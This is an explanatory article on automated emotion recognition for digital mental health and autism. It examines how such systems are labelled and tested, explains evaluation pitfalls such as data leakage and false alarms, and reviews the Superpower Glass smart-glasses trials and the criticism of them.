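# Automated emotion recognition in digital mental health and autism assistive technology: what it promises and how it has been tested

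## What emotion recognition systems measure and how they are judged

Automated emotion recognition is software that infers a person's emotional state or expression from the face, voice, text or bodily signals. It is part of affective computing, which is research on systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotion. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the field in 1997. According to *Emotionally adaptive support* (Schlicher, Li and colleagues, 2025), early researchers worked mostly with healthy people in controlled settings, wearable sensors and mobile devices provided more recordings after 2010, and neural networks took over much of the analysis from about 2018. Mental health has since become a large area of application. Proposals range from therapy apps that adjust to the user's mood to voice tests for depression. Other developers have built tools for autistic people and those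 who care for them.

### From sensor to output

In most of these systems, a sensor makes a recording and software reduces it to features, which are numbers that summarise the recording, such as the average pitch of a voice or the highest heart rate in a given minute. A model, meaning a formula with adjustable parameters, then converts the features into an output. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs as close as possible to a set of reference labels, the answers that the developers treat as correct.

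Ufonia, a London company, uses an automated voice agent to phone eye patients for routine follow-up. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested whether software could detect frustration in those calls. When a patient answers a question with, say, "Some of the time", the phone line delivers 8,000 measurements of the sound per second. WavLM, a neural network already trained on large amounts of speech, turns the sound into lists of numbers, which the researchers pooled into one set for the whole answer. A simple classifier then uses those numbers to label the answer "frustrated" or "not frustrated".

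The choice of features limits what a system can detect. Unlike the approach above, Ufonia's working agent transcribes the answer with speech-to-text software, and a language model works from the words alone. Two patients in the study gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but the annotators heard frustration in only one of them. A model that reads each answer as an isolated line of text cannot tell the two apart. About 59% of patient turns in the calls were one or two words long. Given only the transcript, each of five language models flagged just 3 or 4 of 39 frustrated one-word turns.

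Audio did not help reliably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 from the sound when instructed to attend to delivery, and 4 without that instruction. The WavLM classifier did as well overall as the best language model, but it missed all 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls the researchers added to their original six.

An emotion recognition system can output a word from a fixed list, often based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, or a position on two scales: arousal (how activated the person is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels). Fixed lists make data easy to label and results easy to understand. Schlicher and colleagues point to strong evidence that six categories do not cover what faces express, and to models that did worse on people from cultures outside their training data.

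### Four different targets

In the Ufonia study, "frustrated" means that a patient sounded frustrated to listeners. The claim that the patient was frustrated is a separate one, and so is any claim about the patient's health. A system can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

A man with depression climbs three flights of stairs to a clinic and smiles at the receptionist. His shown emotion, which is what his face and voice display to an observer, is pleasant. His felt emotion, which is what he experiences, may be dread. His bodily arousal is high, mostly because of the stairs, since heart rate and sweating respond to exertion as well as to feeling. He also has a disorder, which has lasted for weeks and does not lift when he smiles. A camera, a question about his mood, a wristband and a diagnostic interview could each give a correct result, but the results would differ because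 each measures something different.

The distinction between a passing emotion and a disorder is especially important in mental health because they occur over different timescales. Standard questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, measure how severe a person's symptoms have been over a period, while emotion models track momentary states. Some researchers are exploring whether these momentary states predict the longer-term scores, but detecting sadness in a person's voice at one moment is not in itself a measure of symptom severity.

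The World Health Organization's *Autism* (2025) describes autism as a diverse group of conditions related to brain development that involve some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication. Other characteristics include a focus on details, difficulty moving from one activity to another and unusual reactions to sensations. About 1 in 127 people had autism in 2021. Some live independently and others need lifelong care, and intellectual functioning ranges from profound impairment to superior levels. Many also have epilepsy, depression, anxiety or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

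Developers have built two kinds of emotion recognition tools for autism. One kind helps an autistic person read other people, so it tries to identify the emotions those people show. The other kind tries to detect the autistic person's own felt emotion or bodily arousal, usually to warn a carer of distress that the person cannot easily report. Evidence that one kind works is not evidence that the other does.

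### What the reference labels can establish

A test that scores a system against labels cannot show that the system is more accurate than those labels, so the first thing to check in any study is where the labels came from.

For voices, the most common source of emotion labels is acting. If an actor is asked to speak a sentence angrily, the clip is labelled "anger". Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *VoxEmo*, assembled 35 collections of emotional speech, of which 28 are acted and 7 come from sources such as podcasts and television. An acted label records the emotion the speaker was trying to show, which listeners may not hear. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, measured how often listeners do hear it, using an Italian collection of 6,902 acted clips, each judged by five people. Individual judgements matched the intended emotion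 66.4% of the time. The most common answer among the five matched it for 79.1% of clips, including 92% of neutral clips and 67% of fear clips.

Acted speech may also be a poor substitute for patients' speech when testing these models. Michael and colleagues tested the same models on patient calls and acted dialogue, roughly matched for answer length. The models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the patient calls. The 95% interval runs from under 1 point to nearly 16, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

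Observers' ratings are more realistic, because the speaker need not be an actor, and they establish how an expression comes across to others. But observers sometimes disagree. The three annotators of the Ufonia calls were unanimous on 78.5% of turns. Such disagreement comes partly from the speech itself, and a single accuracy figure does not show it. When Giordano and colleagues trained models to predict the listeners' most popular answer, accuracy was 92% on clips where all five listeners agreed and 48% on clips where the vote was tied.

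Neither kind of label measures felt emotion. Measuring it requires asking the person, either once or through ecological momentary assessment, which means short questionnaires several times a day in ordinary life. Self-reported labels are scarce, and in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) found only two speech collections in which speakers had rated their own arousal and valence. They took models trained on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them on monologues whose speakers had then rated their own state. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For arousal, the audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of the monologues and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' ratings.

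The models are not the only reason for this, since human observers' ratings of arousal did not agree with the speakers' own ratings either. The speakers' feelings were apparently not audible, or not in a form that strangers could use.

The study's one hopeful exception was content that mattered personally to the speaker, where valence scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. That would suit therapy, where people talk about what matters to them. However, the researchers used a language model to identify the personally significant passages and checked only a tenth of its classifications by hand. The same model then produced the best scores on those passages.

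Written text shows a similar gap. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five language models from 2024 label the same posts. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models did somewhat better than the human readers, and readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race did better than readers who differed. The writers had labelled what they thought each post expressed, so readers and models often missed even the emotion the writer meant to show.

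Self-report also depends on memory when people are asked late, and some people find it hard to answer, especially those with alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing their emotions). Nor can it establish whether someone has a disorder. The usual standard for that is a clinical interview, but clinicians can reach different diagnoses. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients in their usual way. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.28 for major depression and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. A model trained on one clinician's routine depression diagnoses therefore uses labels that a second clinician would often have changed.

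Researchers can make the interview more structured. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, distinguish semi-structured interviews, in which a clinician asks set questions but may probe further and use judgement, from fully scripted ones, which a lay interviewer reads out word for word. Fully scripted interviews may be more consistent but less valid. Many developers skip the interview and use a score from the PHQ-9, a nine-item self-report questionnaire with a total from 0 to 27, as the label. This is convenient, but testing a system against PHQ-9 scores shows only how well it agrees with a questionnaire.

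### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged person has the condition. It depends on how common the condition is among the people tested, so it can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone.

Take 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, and a test with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity.

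| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a test detects 75% of depressed people and wrongly flags 25% of everyone else, then in a group of 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, it will flag 75 people correctly and 225 wrongly. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 25%. If half the group were depressed, that share would rise to 75%. Researchers often balance their samples this way, so their results can look far better than they would in a clinic. Overall accuracy can also mislead. In the original group, the test classifies 750 people correctly, fewer than the 900 it would get right by never flagging anyone.

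One in ten is a realistic rate of major depression. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pools 100 studies of the PHQ-9 with 44,503 participants, of whom 10% had major depression. At a cut-off of 10 points, the questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% against semi-structured interviews, according to a meta-analysis that *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites. In a group of 1,000 people with that rate of depression, it would give 85 correct flags and 135 false ones, so about 39% of flags would be right. A voice test that matched PHQ-9 results perfectly would give the same false flags.

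Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a person is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the system ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but using a test in practice still requires a cut-off, and it is hard to find a reliable one in a small study. In the pooled PHQ-9 data, half the studies had 28 or fewer cases of depression, and the cut-off that looked best in each study ranged from 3 to 18 points.

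### Testing on new people

A score also depends on how the developers divided their recordings between training and testing. A person-independent test includes only people whose data was not used in training. Developers can instead pool everyone's recordings and split them at random, which puts some of each person's recordings in both the training and test sets.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the harm of testing a model on people who are also in its training data, using an imaginary test that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide here because one of the patients is faster than one of the healthy people, and a person-independent test gives an accuracy of roughly 50%. If each person is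 recorded ten times and the 40 recordings are split at random, the training data will almost certainly include a healthy person walking at exactly 0.4, so the model labels any test recording at 0.4 "healthy". Accuracy reaches 100% because the model has learned to recognise the four people, but it has learned nothing useful about the disease.

Voices identify people at least as well as walking speed does. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a test for Parkinson's disease on real voice recordings in which the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.693 once each person's recordings were kept together in either the training set or the test set. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that 45% had put data from the same people in both sets. The median error rate in those studies was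 5.6%, compared with 13% in the studies that kept people separate.

Emotion research has similar problems, most visibly in work with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each person's recordings have strong individual patterns, and *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) calls person-independent testing the only valid measure of a model's use to new people. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) examined a related form of data leakage, in which researchers cut one recording into slices and put some in the training set and others in the test set. On a popular emotion dataset, this raised accuracy from about 53% to nearly 100%. When all slices of a recording were kept in the same set, accuracy stayed near 52%, which is close to guessing. The team then attached electrodes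 to a watermelon, gave the recordings random labels, and saw a similar rise. Of the 101 published papers they reviewed, 58 appeared to have made this error.

Testing a model on new people does not always prevent information from leaking between the training and test data. In some EEG datasets, everyone watches the same video clips, and the label is the emotion that the designers assigned to the clip. A model that can identify the clip from the brain signal can therefore give the right label without detecting the emotion. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) retested three published methods with both new people and new clips, and accuracy dropped by between 2 and 44 percentage points. Developers can also introduce leaks themselves. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, Little, Varoquaux and colleagues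 (2017) note that with a small dataset the developer has seen the test results, and may adjust the model's settings until they look good. They propose either a large test set that is set aside untouched from the start or a replication with a plan registered in advance.

A system that will learn one person's patterns and then monitor that same person should still be trained on that person's data. For a fair test, the recordings should be split by time, with earlier ones used for training and later ones for testing.

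### Three questions for any system

A loose wristband or a bad phone line can distort the data before a model analyzes it. To check whether this affected their calls, Michael and colleagues passed clean acted recordings through a simulated telephone line. One model's score fell by about a point and another's rose by about three, so line quality probably does not explain why emotions were harder to recognize in patients than in actors.

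To test whether a system's output matches the emotional state it claims to detect, the claim has to name that state and the labels have to be evidence about it. A detector that agrees with listeners about which patients sound frustrated can be said to detect frustrated-sounding speech, but its makers would need to ask the patients before claiming that it detects frustration itself.

Clinical utility is whether using a system helps anyone. Accuracy does not guarantee it, because a correct flag does little good if nobody acts on it or if the action doesn't help. Schlicher and colleagues found early signs that emotionally adaptive tools may reduce symptoms and satisfy users, but clinical validation is still limited. Regulators divide these questions into more formal stages, but the underlying test compares people who get the system with people who do not. For the frustration detector, the agent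 would respond to flags in some calls and not in others, and evaluators would count how many patients in each group stayed on the line long enough to mention a symptom.

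## Superpower Glass: smart glasses that name other people's emotions for autistic children

Superpower Glass runs on Google Glass, a small computer worn like glasses, and tells an autistic child which emotion another person's face seems to show, which may differ from what the person feels. A team at Stanford University developed it as a home treatment for children to use for a few weeks, until they had learned to read faces for themselves. The team later compared children who had the glasses with children who did not, so the evidence covers whether the glasses help children as well as how accurately they identify expressions.

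### From the MIT prototypes to Google Glass

The idea predates Google Glass. In the 1990s Rosalind Picard, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed a headset and minicomputer that displayed emotional cues, according to *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the Stanford developers. A later MIT device was more like Stanford's. *An Exploratory Social-Emotional Prosthetic for Autism Spectrum Disorders*, by El Kaliouby, Teeters and Picard, describes a wearable camera with software that analysed the facial expressions and head movements of the person facing the wearer. The researchers wanted to help autistic people during natural conversation, rather than through the structured exercises used in earlier teaching.

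These early aids were not widely adopted, which *Superpower Glass* (2020), a paper on the design of the Stanford system, attributes to obtrusive equipment and the weak expression recognition of the time. Google Glass, released in 2013, was much less obtrusive. Brain Power, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built its own coaching system for smart glasses, and *Feasibility of an Autism-Focused Augmented Reality Smartglasses System for Social Communication* (Liu, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) reported an early test of it. At Stanford, Dennis Wall was looking for new autism therapies when he met Catalin Voss, who was experimenting with Glass, and Nick Haber, who worked on computer vision.

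### How the system works

A camera on the glasses films whatever the child is looking at and streams the video over Wi-Fi to a phone. The Stanford team first tried to analyse the video on the glasses, but the processor overheated and automatically cut the frame rate, which delayed the feedback. Moving the analysis to the phone solved this problem, but the glasses could stream only low-resolution video, so the team made the camera zoom in on each new face.

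On the phone, one program finds the face, a second follows it as the child's head moves, and a third extracts features. A classifier then labels the expression as happiness, anger, surprise, sadness, fear, disgust, contempt or neutral. The developers renamed contempt "meh" for the children.

The edge of a small display at the side of the child's view lights up green whenever the software has found a face. If the face has an expression, the display shows an emoji or a word, and a voice can name the emotion through a bone-conduction speaker. A neutral face produces no emoji. The team first added the green light so that a child would not wait for an emoji when the software had lost the face. Over time they came to regard it as a treatment in its own right, since it rewards the child for looking at someone.

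A commercial system that is right 98% of the time may still fail consistently on a few people. This hardly matters to an advertiser measuring a crowd, but if those people are a child's parents, the glasses are useless to that child. The Stanford software addresses this with "neutral subtraction", storing an estimate of each person's resting face and classifying only the difference between that and the current face. Suppose a grandfather's resting brow scores 0.6 on an invented scale of how lowered it is, from 0 to 1. A classifier using the raw score might label him angry all day. After subtraction, his resting brow scores 0, and only a further frown moves him towards "angry".

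The sessions consist of three activities. In "Capture the Smile", the child tries to produce a given emotion in a relative, for example by telling a joke. In "Guess the Emotion", the relative acts out an emotion and the child names it. Free play has no rules, and the glasses label the facial expressions of whoever is there. Afterwards, parent and child can watch the recordings together in an app that colour-codes the moments by emotion, and discuss, for example, why the mother lost her temper that afternoon.

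The software matters more in some of these activities than in others. In "Guess the Emotion", the caregiver controls the response by hand, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism*. That game made up 39.8% of sessions in the later randomised trial.

### The first home study

*A Wearable Social Interaction Aid for Children with Autism* (2020) summarises the team's first study, a laboratory pilot with 43 children, 23 of them autistic. The children tolerated the glasses and could use the cues to interpret pictures of faces. The pilot showed little about daily life, so the team then tested the glasses at home.

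Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) enrolled 24 families in 2016 for *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*. Five withdrew, and the researchers excluded five more who had not completed three 20-minute sessions a week. The results therefore cover only the 14 families who kept using the device. On average, they had it for 72 days and used it for 409 minutes in total, or roughly 40 minutes a week.

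Parents filled in the Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS-2), a 65-item questionnaire on which higher scores mean greater social difficulty. The average score fell from 80.1 to 72.9, and no child's score rose. Eleven children also took the Emotion Guessing Game, a test the team devised in which the child names 40 expressions that an examiner acts out. Their average rose from 28.5 to 38 correct answers. Twelve of the 14 families reported more eye contact. One boy told his mother that he could read minds, according to *Google Glass Helps Kids with Autism Read Facial Expressions, Stanford Study Finds*, from Stanford Children's Health.

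The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of this the glasses caused. Children may do better on a test the second time, and parents who have spent two months on a treatment may see their child more hopefully. Daniels and colleagues acknowledged that parents might show a placebo effect. They also warned that families willing to travel to Stanford several times might be unusually comfortable with technology.

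The closing interviews showed that ten of the 14 children had noticed the software making mistakes, and that six parents had made their expressions more emphatic because of its accuracy. Exaggerating a smile for the camera also makes it easier for the child to read, so some of the improvement could have come more from parents changing their behaviour than from the emoji.

### The randomised trial

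Voss, Wall and colleagues recruited 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys. All were already receiving applied behavioural analysis, a widely used therapy that often teaches emotions with flash cards. The researchers randomly assigned 40 children to add Superpower Glass to their therapy and 31 to continue with therapy alone. Each week for six weeks, families in the first group were to hold three 20-minute sessions at home with relatives and one with the child's therapist, for a total of eight hours.

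The trial had four primary measures, the main results meant to show whether the treatment worked. *Examining the Efficacy of a Mobile Therapy for Children With Autism*, trials.co's copy of the trial's public registry entry, gives the details.

| Measure | What it covers | Source of the score | Passed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation scale | Social functioning in daily life | Parents' reports | Yes, P = .005 |
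| SRS-2 | Social difficulties linked to autism | Parents' ratings | No |
| NEPSY-II affect recognition | Recognising emotions in photographs of children | The child's answers | No |
| Emotion Guessing Game | Naming emotions that an examiner acts out | The child's answers | No |

Running four tests makes a false positive more likely than running one. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment does nothing, and researchers usually accept a result if its P value is below .05. With four independent tests of a useless treatment, the probability that at least one P value falls below .05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each P value must be below .05 ÷ 4 = .0125. This lowers the probability of any false positive to 1 − 0.9875⁴, or just under 5%.

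Only the Vineland result met the threshold for statistical significance. Children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more than the controls on this scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the difference was a little under a third of a standard deviation. They also did better than the controls on the other three measures, but chance could more easily explain those differences. The team described the Vineland gain as comparable to that from standard therapy.

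The correction accounts only for chance. If something other than the treatment raised one group's scores, a strict threshold would not remove that effect.

### Why critics doubted the result

The specialists in The Transmitter's *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* (2019) mainly complain that parents knew whether their child had the glasses, and that the Vineland scores depended on what parents reported. Control families received no device, not even one with its cues switched off. Rebecca Jones, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine, pointed out that seeing a child in the glasses could change how a parent perceived the child's behaviour. Her own research had found that taking part in a study affects parents' answers even when the child gets no treatment.

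The registry entry lists the outcome assessors as blinded, meaning they did not know which group a child was in, and a trained member of the research team administered the Vineland. Blinding the interviewer helps less than it appears to, because the parent answering the questions still knows the child's group. Daniels and colleagues anticipated this problem and planned to add direct tests of the child by a blinded researcher. On one of these, the NEPSY-II, the difference did not reach significance.

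The one clear gain came from parents' reports, and neither test the children took confirmed it. A placebo effect would produce that pattern. But parents also completed the SRS-2, which missed the threshold too, so a placebo effect alone may not explain the results. The trial also did not rule out that the glasses teach emotion recognition. HCPLive's *Study Explores Efficacy of Wearable Tech for Children with ASD* reports that the researchers thought the study might be underpowered by a factor of two, in which case it could easily have missed a modest effect.

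Attrition was a further problem, as 35 of the 71 children dropped out, 19 before the treatment phase ended and another 16 before the end of follow-up. The researchers used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every child in their assigned group. This prevents a trial from comparing only its most enthusiastic participants with the controls. However, it cannot recover missing scores, and any method of estimating them relies on assumptions about the children who left.

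Those who stayed used the glasses for about half the recommended time, around four hours in all. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, took the dropouts and low use as hints that children might not like the device, which may be uncomfortable or get in the way of natural interaction. Wall instead concluded that more games would encourage more use, which should bring larger gains. In the earlier home study, children who had the glasses for longer did not improve significantly more. But that study was a weak test of Wall's idea, because it had only 14 families and used the number of days the glasses were at home as a rough proxy for use.

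Six weeks after treatment ended, the Vineland improvement had disappeared. This is a problem for a device meant to teach a skill and then become unnecessary. The two groups could not be compared fairly at that point, because the control children were not tested a second time before receiving the glasses. James Rehg, a computer scientist then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said he would have had more faith in the treatment if the effects had lasted or the other tests had improved.

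Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned the goal. In her view, most autistic children can recognise emotions but struggle to work out from the context why someone feels that way and what to do about it. In the developers' own example, a boy called Jimmy is sorting the cutlery while his mother rushes to make dinner, and she begins to shout. His glasses label her face "angry", but he still has to work out that the cutlery is the reason and that he should stop or ask. Teaching only the child also addresses just one side of what researchers call the double empathy problem, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other.

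A smaller concern is that the team first submitted the trial to the registry in June 2018, two months after the last appointment. Registering a trial in advance prevents researchers from choosing their main measures after seeing the results. A later version of the entry, reproduced on the trial-listing site Syfrah, lists three primary measures and moves the NEPSY-II to the secondary ones. Neither point overturns the Vineland result, because the threshold with three measures would be about .017 and the p-value of .005 passes either way. But the registry entry is not evidence that the team chose its measures beforehand.

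### The developers' case

The developers point out that families can wait 18 months for behavioural therapy, and that children who begin young tend to benefit most. They argue that even a modest treatment could be valuable if parents could start it at home without a specialist. In *Smart Glasses May Help Children With Autism Recognize Emotions* (Psychiatric News, 2019), Wall said he would ideally test the glasses on children who were still waiting for therapy. Such a test would better reflect the intended use, since every child in the trial already had a therapist.

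He also preferred live faces to flash cards because a photograph captures one version of a smile, and a child may learn the wrong thing from it. If the man on the "angry" card has a beard, the child may connect beards with anger. Practice with relatives avoids this and takes place where the child will need the skill.

Parents' accounts also encouraged the team. One wrote that "it's almost like a switch was turned" and that their son was now looking at them when he talked. The developers kept hearing such stories from a small group of families. If a few children benefit greatly and most hardly at all, an average gain of 4.58 points describes neither group well. The trial was too small to let researchers predict which children would benefit greatly, and it had no sham device, so even a striking change in one child is hard to attribute to the glasses.

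A year after the trial, Wall, Voss and Haber wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that they were confident the system worked, "but to be honest, we don't really know why". They listed as possible reasons the emotion labels, the green box that draws attention to faces, and the extra time that families spend interacting. They also asked whether different children benefit for different reasons. The article credits the glasses with improving emotion recognition, a claim better supported by the uncontrolled home study than by the randomised trial, in which neither recognition test met the threshold for statistical significance.

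### A trial that would separate the explanations

If the benefit comes from the emotion labels, emotion recognition software is the treatment, and better software should make the treatment more effective. If it comes from the green box, a simple face detector would be enough. If it comes from family play, parents could provide that benefit without buying any glasses.

Comparing the glasses with ordinary therapy cannot separate the effects of the three ingredients, because the treated children get them all at once. A trial could separate them by removing one ingredient at a time.

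| Group | Therapy as usual | Glasses, games and video review | Green box | Emotion labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green box only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blank display | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Therapy alone | Yes | No | No | No |

Comparing the full system with the green box alone would measure what the emotion labels add, and comparing the green box with a blank display would measure the effect of the box. Children with a blank display would still wear the glasses and play the games, and their parents would still hope for results, so comparing them with children who receive only therapy would measure the combined effect of play and expectation.

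The most important group missing from the 2019 trial is the blank-display group. Its families could play "Guess the Emotion" as before, with the parent confirming each answer, but the app would have to hide the emotion colours in the recordings. Researchers would tell all families with glasses that they were testing several versions, but not which one was complete, though some families would guess. Observers could score videos of the children not wearing the glasses, without knowing which group each child was in. Parents' hopes could influence these scores less.

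Stanford began a partial version in September 2019. trials.co's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* describes two groups of children aged 4 to 8, one using "Facial Engagement" software and the other "Emotion Recognition" software. Both groups were to use the glasses with their parents about three times a week for four weeks. The comparison might have separated the effect of attention to faces from the effect of emotion labels. It could not have isolated the effect of family play, because both groups had it, and the trial was not blinded. The team stopped the trial because of COVID-19 after enrolling 20 children. The earlier trial had 71, which was probably already too few.

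In the phone game GuessWhat, a caregiver holds the phone to their forehead, the child imitates the face on the screen, and the caregiver guesses what it is. The child wears no glasses and gets no labels for other people's expressions. After four weeks, 72 autistic children had gained 5.27 points on the Vineland socialisation scale. The study had no control group, so the gain includes any improvement that would have happened without the game and cannot be compared directly with the 4.58-point difference between groups in the glasses trial. Still, it makes family play a serious alternative to the emotion labels as an explanation for the glasses trial's result.

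### What became of the product

Wall had founded Cognoa, a company that held an exclusive licence from Stanford to sell the therapy. On 6 February 2019, almost seven weeks before the trial appeared online, Cognoa (2019) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its autism treatment "breakthrough" status. The designation speeds up a device's review but does not permit its sale. According to MedTech Dive, the company intended the treatment to supplement existing therapy. Green called the trial "science's use as a marketing exercise". Stanford, Cognoa, Wall and his colleagues declined to comment to The Transmitter.

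In the spring of 2020 the developers still expected Cognoa to turn the prototype into something doctors could prescribe, and they planned for it to run on other brands of smart glasses as well as Google's. Cognoa had by then started a small usability study, listed on trials.co as *Cognoa Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD) Digital Therapeutic Engagement and Usability Study*. Children aged 3 to 8 were to use Cognoa's treatment at home four to six times a week for four weeks while their parents reported on its usability and on the child's social skills. The entry describes a smartphone app with sections for the caregiver and the child but does not mention glasses, so the company may already have been testing a different form of the treatment.

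Ten families enrolled before Cognoa ended the study in July 2020, citing COVID-19 and limited recruitment. Cognoa analysed no Vineland scores, so the study gave no evidence for or against the treatment. In a registry entry last updated in August 2023, four and a half years after the breakthrough announcement, Cognoa still listed the device as neither approved nor cleared by the FDA. The company's diagnostic device, Canvas Dx, is a separate product, and its progress is not evidence about whether the glasses help children.

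### Newer systems

Later tools do more than name the emotion on a face. EMooly is a tablet game that teaches emotions through stories and practice. The child scans a favourite object with the camera and picks an emotion, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes a short story that includes both. The caregiver then makes a matching face and the child copies it, while software checks both expressions. Finally, the child looks for the right cartoon face among several that seem to float around the room. The story gives a reason for the emotion, which partly answers Kasari's objection.

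Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the game *EMooly* on 24 autistic children, with an average age of six, at two special education centres. Half played the game and half went through slides with the same cartoon characters and stories from the same language model. This comparison is stronger than the Stanford trial's because both groups had a lesson, a tablet and an adult's attention. On a ten-question quiz, the EMooly group improved by 1.5 points on average and the slide group fell by 0.41 (P = .015 for the difference).

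However, the whole visit lasted about 40 minutes, and the children took the second quiz, which was about the faces of cartoon animals, straight after the lesson. One child improved by six points, a third of the EMooly group's total gain. Without that child, the average improvement would have been about 1.1 points. The result is a promising sign of short-term learning, but the study did not examine whether children remembered the lesson a week later or could apply it to a classmate's face. The comparison also tested the game as a whole, so it is unknown how much its expression recognition contributed.

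SocialMind, which Bufang Yang and colleagues presented in 2025, also uses glasses, but it suggests what the wearer might say next and displays the suggestions in augmented reality during the conversation. A language model bases them on what the other person says and on cues such as facial expressions and gestures. In a study with 20 users, engagement was 38.3% higher than with the systems used for comparison. The study tested a general conversation aid, not a treatment for autism, so it doesn't show whether autistic people would find a stream of suggestions helpful or distracting.

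The University of Cambridge is studying that kind of live feedback, with autistic people involved from the design stage. The Autism Research Centre's *Smart Glasses* project will first test how well current software identifies mental states in existing recordings of actors. As with the Ufonia calls, success on actors may not carry over to ordinary conversation. To explore real-life use, the researchers are also working with Emteq Labs, whose glasses detect signals linked to facial expressions and emotional responses. In focus groups and consultations, autistic people will advise on whether the feedback is useful, what language it should use and how the team should test it. The researchers have not yet reported any results and expect to share them in October 2028.

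## Software that reads autistic people's facial expressions

Superpower Glass labels the faces of the people around an autistic child. Other software analyses the autistic person's own face to infer an emotion or help identify autism. Inferring an emotion this way works only if facial movements follow feelings closely enough and patterns learned from other people's faces also hold for autistic people. Psychologists disagree about the first condition, and recent measurements cast doubt on the second.

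### Can a face reveal a feeling?

Many researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible movements such as lowering the brows or raising the corners of the lips. The codes record these movements without identifying their causes. The dispute is over the next step, in which a researcher or a program interprets lowered brows, widened eyes and tightened lips as anger.

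*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether emotions can be inferred from facial expressions. In a typical experiment, psychologists try to provoke an emotion, for example with a short film clip, then ask people what they feel and classify their facial movements. The largest pooled analysis in the review covers 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the figures for single emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. In *Scientific American*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, put the figure for anger at about 35%, including partial scowls.

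An angry person usually does not scowl. Interpreting a scowl also requires knowing how often people scowl when they are not angry, and the review could not give an overall rate because most studies had not reported one. Suppose a camera checks a man's face at 2,000 moments, and he is angry at 100 of them and scowls at 35 of those 100. If he also scowls at 5% of the other 1,900 moments, because he is concentrating or confused, that adds 95 scowls, and only 27% of his scowls come from anger. If he scowls at 1% of those 1,900 moments instead, 65% of his scowls come from anger.

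Smiles can also be an unreliable sign of happiness. People can deliberately produce even a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and which psychologists have long thought shows genuine happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted Duchenne smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

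When asked to show how they look when angry or afraid, people make the predicted face much more consistently than they do during real episodes of emotion. Barrett and colleagues suggest that they may be acting out a shared stereotype. Skilled posers do not always follow the stereotype. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, and viewers judged the faces differently once they knew the scenario.

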